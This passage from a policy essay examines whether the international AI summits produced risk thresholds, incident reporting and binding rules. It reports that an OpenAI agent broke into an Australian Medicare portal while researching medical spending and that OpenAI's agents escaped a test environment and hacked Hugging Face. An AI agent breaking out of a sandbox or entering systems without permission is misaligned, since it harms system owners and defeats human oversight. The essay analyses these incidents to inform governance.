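The same gap appears within the British government. At Seoul, the head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised that countries would set thresholds together. In January 2026, an MP or peer asked the department whether it had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger government action. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, who did not answer yes or no. He explained that four other departments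 manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that his own department "does not set thresholds" in other departments' areas.

A few weeks later, another minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute tests frontier models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception", according to Westminster Brief. Both answers can be true, since the institute may well have a list of capabilities it looks for and the government may still have no rule about what happens when a model has one. Testers would then be giving ministers feedback with no control action attached.

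In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The ministers' 2024 list included getting around safeguards, but they never set a threshold for it, so governments had no agreed way to tell whether this incident qualified as severe.

### Were thresholds scientifically premature?

The ministers' best defence is that nobody knew enough to write the thresholds, and the survey gives this some support. The table shows respondents' average rating of each statement, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

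| Statement | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| It is unclear which mitigations would be adequate | 1.13 |
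| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The score of zero best supports the defence, because Schuett and colleagues attribute it mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. Aviation regulators can require that the probability of a catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight-hour because they have decades of data on a machine with one purpose. As participants noted at Paris, frontier models keep changing, have little incident history and can serve almost any purpose.

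This is a good argument against a numerical limit with an automatic ban. It is weaker against the ministers' plan, which was to develop proposals for consideration, because proposals can be rough. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, a group of Western and Chinese scientists published five red lines in plain language, covering replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The experts in the survey also cared much less about numbers than about outside verification, and outsiders can verify a threshold stated in words if it is specific enough to test.

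The Centre for Future Generations addressed the same objection before the Paris summit. It argued that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than having none until the evidence improved, and noted that radiology and food safety rely on expert consensus where experimental data are thin. At the Paris session, someone answered the claim that AI is too new by noting that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. Neither argument shows that interim AI thresholds would have been good, since a badly chosen one might have exempted dangerous models, and companies might have trained models to stay just under it.

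The survey can't settle the matter. It didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so it may have biased people towards wanting them, and over 60% of respondents who gave a location were in the US, the UK or France. Awkwardly for the defence, private-sector respondents were much less worried than others about the limits of model evaluations (0.67 against 1.46). They may have known the tests better or had a stronger interest in trusting them, but the group was too small for the difference to be reliable.

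Scientific uncertainty doesn't explain the silence either. If the evidence was too thin, ministers could have told the Paris summit so, listed what was missing and set a new date. They had already acknowledged at Seoul that they needed more data on some risks. In his introduction to an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, published as *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg offers another explanation, which is that governments disagree sharply about which risks matter, particularly richer and poorer countries. Better evaluations would do little to resolve that disagreement. Scientific uncertainty is probably why there are no numbers, while disagreement and the change of priorities at Paris are probably why there is no draft.

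### After Paris

The idea survived mostly among campaigners and researchers. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to reach an international agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. A post on the OECD's AI policy site presented Seoul as evidence that governments already recognised the need. A non-profit that co-presented the campaign then brought over 140 people to a meeting in London, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

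The language came up again in September 2026, when Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked the Human Rights Council for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026).

Two weeks later, Finland and Norway led a joint call by Singapore, the EU and other governments, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold would therefore trigger a response, but only a meeting. The US and China did not join the call.

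Those two countries do share one limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It limits how governments use AI, not what companies' models may be capable of. Even this limit is loosely worded. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University argues for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

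The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold shared by all member states, using 10^25 training operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. But this threshold did not come from the Seoul plan, and it measures the computing power used to train a model. The experts in the survey broadly agreed that computing power alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a new Paris Call on AI safety and security with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report based on the Canadian prime minister's announcement. The evaluations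 are to cover malicious use and loss of control, roughly the two categories from Seoul. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Neither account mentions a threshold. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, and the UK said it would pursue international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

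## What safety information do the summits move, and to whom?

The summits have mostly moved information about how to test AI models, and mostly among the government specialists who do the testing. Governments learn little from it about what a particular AI system has just done. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government learned of it about twelve weeks later in an email from OpenAI.

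A clause that constrains nobody can still supply feedback, but only if the information describes the process, reaches somebody who can affect it, and arrives in time for them to act.

### What the leaders said they might share

The Seoul Statement of Intent, the annex on safety science reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has the fullest list of things governments might tell each other. In it, ten national leaders and the EU named seven steps that they "may" take. Five concern the means of studying AI: using existing initiatives, building up each other's capacity for research and testing, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and datasets, setting up shared technical resources, and promoting better security in research. The other two would provide information about AI systems themselves. Governments might share information about models' capabilities,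 limitations and risks "as appropriate", and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

The leaders didn't say what counts as an incident, who would watch for one, or whom the watchers would tell. Their list covers the exchange of information between governments but not how a government gets it in the first place, and no company signed the statement. Governments mostly don't have this information, because a developer is the first to know what its unreleased model can do and often the only one to know what its agents have done. For Japan's institute to learn something about an American model from the UK's institute, the UK must first get it from the company.

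The leaders also wanted cooperation based on "reciprocity", which may discourage sharing safety information with countries that have no frontier developer, since those countries have the least to offer in return. They also have the fewest other ways to get this information.

As with the thresholds, British officials described the plan as firmer than it was. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a press release from the day of the signing, changed the plan's "may include" to "will include". According to the release, the institutes' cooperation would cover information about models and the monitoring of incidents "where they occur".

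Some information passes from a developer to an institute, but under deals separate from the summits. In July 2025 the UK signed a memorandum with OpenAI that includes sharing the company's technical information with the UK's institute. According to an Australian Department of Finance summary released under freedom-of-information law, the memorandum is non-binding and doesn't stop the UK from making similar arrangements with other companies. The UK could in principle pass on what it learns to other governments, but OpenAI would probably share less if it expected nine others to read the same material.

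### The network of institutes

The leaders ended the Statement of Intent with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They fulfilled it within six months, which governments have not done with most of their summit statements. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

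Germany and Italy signed the Statement of Intent but aren't separate members of the network. Kenya is a member, although it signed only the ministers' text at Seoul. China and India are not members, so even a perfect warning system within the network would not reach them or most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

Members started with a pilot test. Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all evaluated Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists the three benchmarks they used, none of which measures a dangerous capability: GSM8K (school-level maths problems), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general-knowledge questions in many languages).

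The pilot compared the three teams' testing methods. Two teams can give the same model the same questions and get different scores if one allows longer answers or more randomness in word choice. The teams therefore recorded these choices, met weekly to compare them, and discussed how the differences affected the results. They also ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well the tools could work together. Regulators need to know whether their methods give consistent results before they can rely on each other's tests, but consistent results don't show that a model is safe.

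The next two exercises were closer to safety. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published on the first day of the Paris summit, describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and an institute is unlikely to notice failures in languages its staff don't speak. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work with Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. Australia contributed through researchers at its national science agency, among others. The department doesn't name the US among the participants.

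The same three countries led an exercise on AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. So members were working together on agents and cybersecurity by July 2025, about a year before the Australian break-in, but the purpose was again to improve shared testing methods. An exercise like this can show institutes how to test for a kind of misbehaviour, and perhaps how often it occurs in tests, but they still need someone to tell them when it happens outside a test.

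### A new name and a narrower job

Members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS research conference, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK, whose institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, and links that science to public trust and so to the adoption of AI. The document doesn't mention incidents. The Australian department now uses the new name on its pages about the 2025 tests, which the members ran under the old name.

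When the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance document, written for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies or governments. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable, and run and track tests, including common debugging tips. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

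Elicitation matters for safety because an evaluator who prompts a model badly may conclude that it can't help with a cyberattack when it can, and a regulator who relies on that result will have a false process model. The guidance could therefore improve feedback that other people collect, but it creates no new feedback, since nobody has to send evaluation results to the network or to a government.

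Two of the pieces that members published separately on open questions help explain what information the network can share. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but should withhold sensitive material such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and details of how they got past a model's safeguards. This is sensible, because publishing that material would help attackers. Institutes would therefore need a private channel for the most important findings, which are the least suitable for public guidance.

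France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform, and to ask who will make it and which results would change the next step. By these criteria, the network's own output is poorly suited to decisions about restricting a dangerous model and better suited to decisions about using AI. NAAIMES (2026), as the renamed network is abbreviated, writes in the guidance that businesses and governments will need good measurement "to assess how to best adopt AI". This has some safety value, because a hospital can decide not to use an unreliable model, but the hospital has no power over the developer.

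### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use assessments like it to "guide and align" their policies, "where appropriate", and the ministers resolved to work together on future reports. The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report gives governments a common account of what AI can do, which risks have good evidence behind them and where experts disagree, so a ministry with no AI specialists can start from the same evidence as the UK or the US. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments.

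An evidence review is like a review of research on metal fatigue, while live feedback is like an inspection record. An aviation regulator would want the research review when deciding how often airlines must inspect engine mounts, but it wouldn't show which aircraft has a crack today. Leveson writes that a process model has to include how the parts of the system relate, how the system can change, and its current state. An evidence review can supply much of the first two but not the third, because the experts have to wait for evidence, weigh it and agree on wording, and then governments wait for the next edition. For example, an edition published in February couldn't have reported a break-in that happened in June 2026.

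### The Trusted AI Commons

The New Delhi Declaration adds one more channel, the Trusted AI Commons. In the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the endorsers describe it as open to all, with a voluntary guidance note. The Commons could help the many endorsers outside the network, since a ministry could translate a benchmark that somebody else built.

However, a platform open to everyone can't hold the kind of material that Canada's institute would withhold. In the passage on the Commons, the endorsers also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" but don't ask companies to report the results to governments.

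The table compares the channels.

| Channel | What it carries | From whom to whom | How often | What the receiver can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | A list of things to share, including incidents | Signatories to each other | Not specified | Nothing until somebody shares something |
| Network's joint tests | Comparisons of testing methods, and tests of safety behaviour | Institutes to each other and the public | Three between autumn 2024 and July 2025 | Test models more reliably |
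| Network's guidance | Advice on running evaluations | Institutes to outside evaluators | First document in July 2026 | Produce comparable results |
| International AI Safety Report | A review of the evidence | Independent experts to governments | Full editions about a year apart | Judge which risks need rules |
| Trusted AI Commons | Tools, benchmarks and best practices | Unnamed contributors to anyone | Not specified | Adapt the tools to local needs |

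Only the first row mentions incidents.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026, AI agents began to access real computer systems without permission, which gave governments a practical reason to want information about incidents. The Australian case has the best-documented timeline, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When the agent couldn't get the data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

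The dates below are in Australian Eastern time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reviewed the tabled documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
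| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness that the agent used | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email because it starts from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

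OpenAI took longest to notice what its agent had done, and did so only when it went back over billions of evaluation and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company then took another four weeks, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had been wrong to wait. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his view that it is better to inform people even with partial information. For a controller this is usually right, because a mistaken early warning takes up some staff time, while a late warning leaves a weakness open for months.

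The email itself was good feedback. OpenAI described the weakness and what the agent had done with it, and offered a briefing and evidence. But it sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. She also said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The briefing took place twelve days after the email arrived.

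At the inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have found out about the break-in without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look at why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was public long before September, but it gave Services Australia no particular reason to check the Medicare portal.

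### Did any summit-born body carry the warning?

No safety information arrived in time. The Australian AI Safety Institute was best placed to receive it, but was among the offices that learned nine days after OpenAI's email. If another country's institute knew earlier, the news had not reached the Australian one.

Australia's leaders supported AI safety institutes at Seoul in May 2024, but in August 2025 a release quoting the head of the advocacy group Good Ancestors still described the country as the only Seoul signatory without one (EIN Presswire, *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*, 2025). The government then committed $29.9 million to establish an institute in early 2026. *National AI Plan*, an announcement by the governing Australian Labor Party, says the purpose is to make sure that the government is "monitoring and responding to risks".

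According to the Attorney-General's Department, by the middle of the year the institute had started safety testing of frontier systems and finished a project on the risks of multiple agents. The resulting study, its first publication, examined what can go wrong when agents interact across organisations. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered the study on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had the Medicare incident on file. The institute was thus publishing on risks from agents while a developer held evidence of a serious incident in the institute's own country, and it had no source of information about that incident.

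OpenAI's public reports did not fill the gap either. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six cases. These did not include the Medicare break-in, although OpenAI had told Services Australia about it six days earlier. The framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, which Tom's Hardware suggests is why the break-in was left out. Delaying publication can be justified while a weakness remains open, but it makes a confidential way to inform governments more important.

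Governments put incident monitoring on the Seoul list, so it seems fair to judge the network of evaluators by a break-in, even though cybersecurity agencies already deal with break-ins. Services Australia alerted the national cyber security centre on 15 September, four days before the AI institute heard. A cybersecurity agency needs the report to close the hole in the portal, while an AI institute needs it to learn why the agent went through the hole unasked and whether other agents would do the same.

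Answering that second question requires reports from many incidents. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents, and had confirmed that agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Each organisation learned about its own case, but OpenAI could see all of them, so it could judge whether the behaviour was becoming more common or which safeguards had failed. A government that received only the Medicare email would have had to guess. Pooling such reports is probably the most useful thing a network of institutes could do with the Seoul leaders' list, and no single institute could do it as well.

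The institutes' stated role is another obstacle, because in the Statement of Intent the leaders commend institutes for work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Like the ministers' sentence on frameworks, this doesn't cover internal models. The agent that broke into the portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Members could still choose to look at such systems, since the leaders' phrase doesn't forbid it.

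### Australia's answer

Australia responded by planning its own law. A government taskforce reviewed the incident, with the AI Safety Institute taking part, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He told reporters that these included requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately and open their models for evaluation.

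The written recommendation is weaker. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from the incident-tracking site Bot Mutiny, quotes the recommendation that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and OpenAI has told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

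A law like this would get information from the company to a government, a step the Seoul leaders left out, but it wouldn't change the exchange between governments. The Australian government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the other nine members of the network can learn what went wrong only if Australia tells them privately. The Statement of Intent lets Australia decide whether doing so is "appropriate".

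## Do the summits shape agendas, and do those agendas lead to rules?

The Seoul leaders put incident monitoring on their agenda in May 2024, but the Australian government did not consider a reporting law until a break-in prompted it to. Most items on the summits' agendas have not led to rules. Company safety frameworks are the main exception. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish them, and California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. How much credit the summits deserve depends on whether legislators would have required the frameworks anyway, by copying what a few companies already did.

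### Who sets the agenda

Each host shapes its summit's agenda by choosing the themes, deciding whom to invite and organising the drafting, because the series has no charter or standing secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo with 30 authors from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, calls the series an "improvised sequence of summits". The memo describes this informality as a strength because governments could meet regularly without first negotiating a founding document. But the memo, written shortly before the Paris summit, also warns that the first hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might lack.

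A host's preferences show in the wording of a declaration. In the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris text, the signatories align their work with the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an earlier French initiative whose name reappears in the statement's title. The New Delhi declaration opens with a Sanskrit maxim about welfare for all and sorts its contents into seven "Chakras". NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) says the outcome closely mirrors the approach NDTV had expected India to push.

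Hosts don't work alone, though. A working group on AI governance spent seven months preparing for Paris. Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a repost of the co-chairs' account, lists the group's members as 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. One co-chair was a French diplomat and the other, Abhishek Singh, came from India's technology ministry, so the next host was already involved. The group tried to map the field of AI governance, but the drafters decided not to claim this mapping in the final statement.

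A host can also propose a subject and fail to get it adopted. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit, called for a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. The summit produced a platform for public interest AI, but the signatories did not found a World AI Organization, the only one of the three proposals that could have constrained a developer.

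Governments can also pass items on to the next meeting. At Bletchley they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. At Seoul the ministers planned two pieces of work for the French summit, the final version of the scientific report on AI safety and the threshold proposals, but only the report was delivered. The New Delhi endorsers look forward to "continued cooperation" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) but name no next summit, although Switzerland has since agreed to host one in 2027.

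### Four agendas

Five of the Paris priorities below come from HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, and the sixth, accessibility, comes from the Embedding Project's online summary of the statement.

| Summit | Themes | Place of frontier safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley | A shared understanding of frontier AI risks; risk-based policies in each country | The whole agenda |
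| Seoul | Safety; innovation; inclusivity | One theme of three, with six of the ministers' 13 paragraphs on the themes |
| Paris | Accessibility; open, ethical and safe AI; innovation without market concentration; work; sustainability; international cooperation | Part of one priority of six |
| New Delhi | Human capital; social empowerment; trustworthy AI; energy efficiency; science; access to AI resources; economic growth and social good | Part of one pillar of seven |

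Counting headings is a crude measure. Bletchley's two-part agenda, for example, is narrower than the declaration around it, in which governments also raise bias, privacy and deceptive content. But the agenda set out work for governments, and much of that work happened. The first part led to the International AI Safety Report. The second part listed transparency by developers, evaluation metrics, testing tools and public expertise. A year later, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks, and the network of safety institutes had run its first joint test.

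One reason may be that the UK hosted at Bletchley and co-chaired at Seoul, so one government helped manage the list for both meetings. The two hosts gave safety a definite place at Seoul. According to the UK government, national leaders discussed innovation, inclusivity and the Bletchley commitments in a virtual session, and ministers discussed safety, sustainability and resilience the next day. The list changed when France became host. Leveson and Thomas accept that a manager who assigns priorities exercises a form of control, and at the summits that role passes to a new host almost every time.

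### The pledge that leaders "note"

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of whether an agenda can become a rule, because they have a text, a deadline and a list of signatories. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the Seoul summit with sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

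AGORA's database has an unofficial copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it chose them. It will describe how it plans to keep risk below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Each company was to publish a framework covering all this by the French summit.

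This does better on the working test than any clause in the declarations. It names each company, sets a due date for the framework, and attaches a condition to the promise to stop. The companies also agree that the public should get information about how they carry out the promises, unless this would increase risk or disproportionately reveal sensitive commercial information.

However, the company that might have to stop also sets the threshold, runs the assessment and interprets the result. Its home government gives input on thresholds "as appropriate". A company may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments provide for no consequence beyond bad publicity if a company breaks them.

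The leaders' declaration doesn't fill any of these gaps, because the leaders only "note" the commitments. They could easily have promised to check at Paris which companies had delivered.

The idea also predates the summit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the time of the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the commitments as inspired by those three companies' frameworks. The summit added a deadline and a much longer list of companies.

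### What the companies published

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows which signatories published the frameworks they promised. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, seven of the twenty had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other eleven had published the promised frameworks. By December 2025 Nvidia had too, but six signatories still had nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, presumably by adding IBM and Samsung, and notes that they include all three Chinese signatories.

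The timing suggests that the deadline influenced the companies that met it. The update *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al., 2025) reported that companies had announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. Only Nvidia's came after METR's March list, so at least six companies must have published theirs in the first three months of the year, around the Paris summit. Some might have published without a summit, because EU rules for general-purpose models were due to apply that August, but the clustering is hard to explain without the Paris deadline.

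The frameworks vary a lot in how closely they follow the pledge. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's December analysis of the twelve frameworks is more favorable but still shows gaps. Nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, though the commitments ask every signatory for them. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft appear on both of METR's lists, so six of the twenty signatories had published conditions for halting both.

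Even a framework with every element can leave the company a lot of discretion. xAI, for example, outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria modelled on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they say may be natural in a young field, but they also found the promises so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. A regulator in that position can't meet the observability condition.

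### Anthropic drops its pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

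Anthropic (2026) gives more reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, a more powerful model is available. This difficulty supports the claim that the Seoul ministers' thresholds were scientifically premature, since Anthropic had far better access to its models than any ministry. The company also blamed slow government action and higher-level safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

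The new policy includes a published safety roadmap and risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets "rather than being hard commitments", and outside experts will review the risk reports in some circumstances. The public may well learn more about Anthropic's models under this version than under the old one. In control terms, Anthropic has improved the feedback and removed a constraint. It has revised the policy three more times since, most recently in May 2026, according to the policy's version history.

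This change probably did not break the Seoul pledge as worded, which is part of the problem. The companies had agreed that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain any changes, and Anthropic explained its change at length. One could argue that the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model still stands, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. But the commitments don't assign anyone to decide that, and the governments that announced them set up no procedure for raising the question.

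Anthropic credits the old policy with having pushed it to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and in May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards the policy called for. A voluntary threshold can evidently change what a company does while the burden is tolerable.

### From frameworks to law

California's Senate Bill 53 shows the clearest trace of the frameworks. The provision that METR reproduces requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Much of this turns the Seoul pledge into a legal requirement, and the bill adds a legal duty to do what the framework promises. Unlike the pledge, the bill passes the working test, because breaking a statute has legal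 consequences.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In Measure 4.1, which METR also quotes, signatories agree to define tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The Seoul companies had similarly agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

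Similar wording doesn't prove that one text came from the other, and the Californian provision doesn't mention Seoul. People close to the texts disagree about the ancestry, or at least emphasise different parts of it:

- *The Future of the AI Summit Series* presents the summit commitments as a platform on which the EU code built. Two of the memo's authors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped to lead the drafting of the code, which makes this about the nearest thing to a drafter's statement. But the code was still a draft when the memo came out, and with 30 authors nobody can tell who wrote the sentence.
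- Anthropic writes that the principles behind voluntary company standards, its own among them, "helped to inform" early AI policy, and gives Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code as examples. It doesn't mention Seoul.
- GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls company frameworks a foundation for the same two state laws and for the AI Act.

Anthropic has an interest in crediting its own policy, and several of the memo's authors want the summits to continue, so each has some reason to favour its own account. But the accounts are compatible. The content came from the companies, and Seoul probably made it easier to legislate, because lawmakers could ask for what most leading developers had already promised to do. Neither Anthropic's account nor GovAI's includes Illinois, which also has a frontier AI law, so the evidence for a link there is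 thinner.

Writing frameworks into law also has a drawback. The California provision relies on thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the state requires a company to have limits and keep to them but does not choose them. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found then becomes an enforcement problem, because nobody can prove that a company broke a promise with no definite content. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can loosen its voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators read.

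### What was already under way

Some of the rules associated with the summits would have existed without them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. The Act provides for codes of practice, so the EU would have had one without the Seoul summit, which can only have influenced its content.

The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance also originated separately from the summits. UN work on AI was already under way in May 2024, when the Seoul leaders' declaration, reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, welcomed a recent General Assembly resolution on AI and the discussions on a Global Digital Compact, and looked forward to the final report of the Secretary-General's advisory body. UN members adopted the compact that September and agreed in it to create both the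 panel and the dialogue. The International AI Safety Report may have helped by showing that a large group of scientists could produce a scientific review of AI. The UN process now seems to be influencing the summits. Swiss officials told a workshop in May 2026 that they wanted to avoid duplicating the Global Dialogue, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

| Outcome | What existed before | What the summits probably added |
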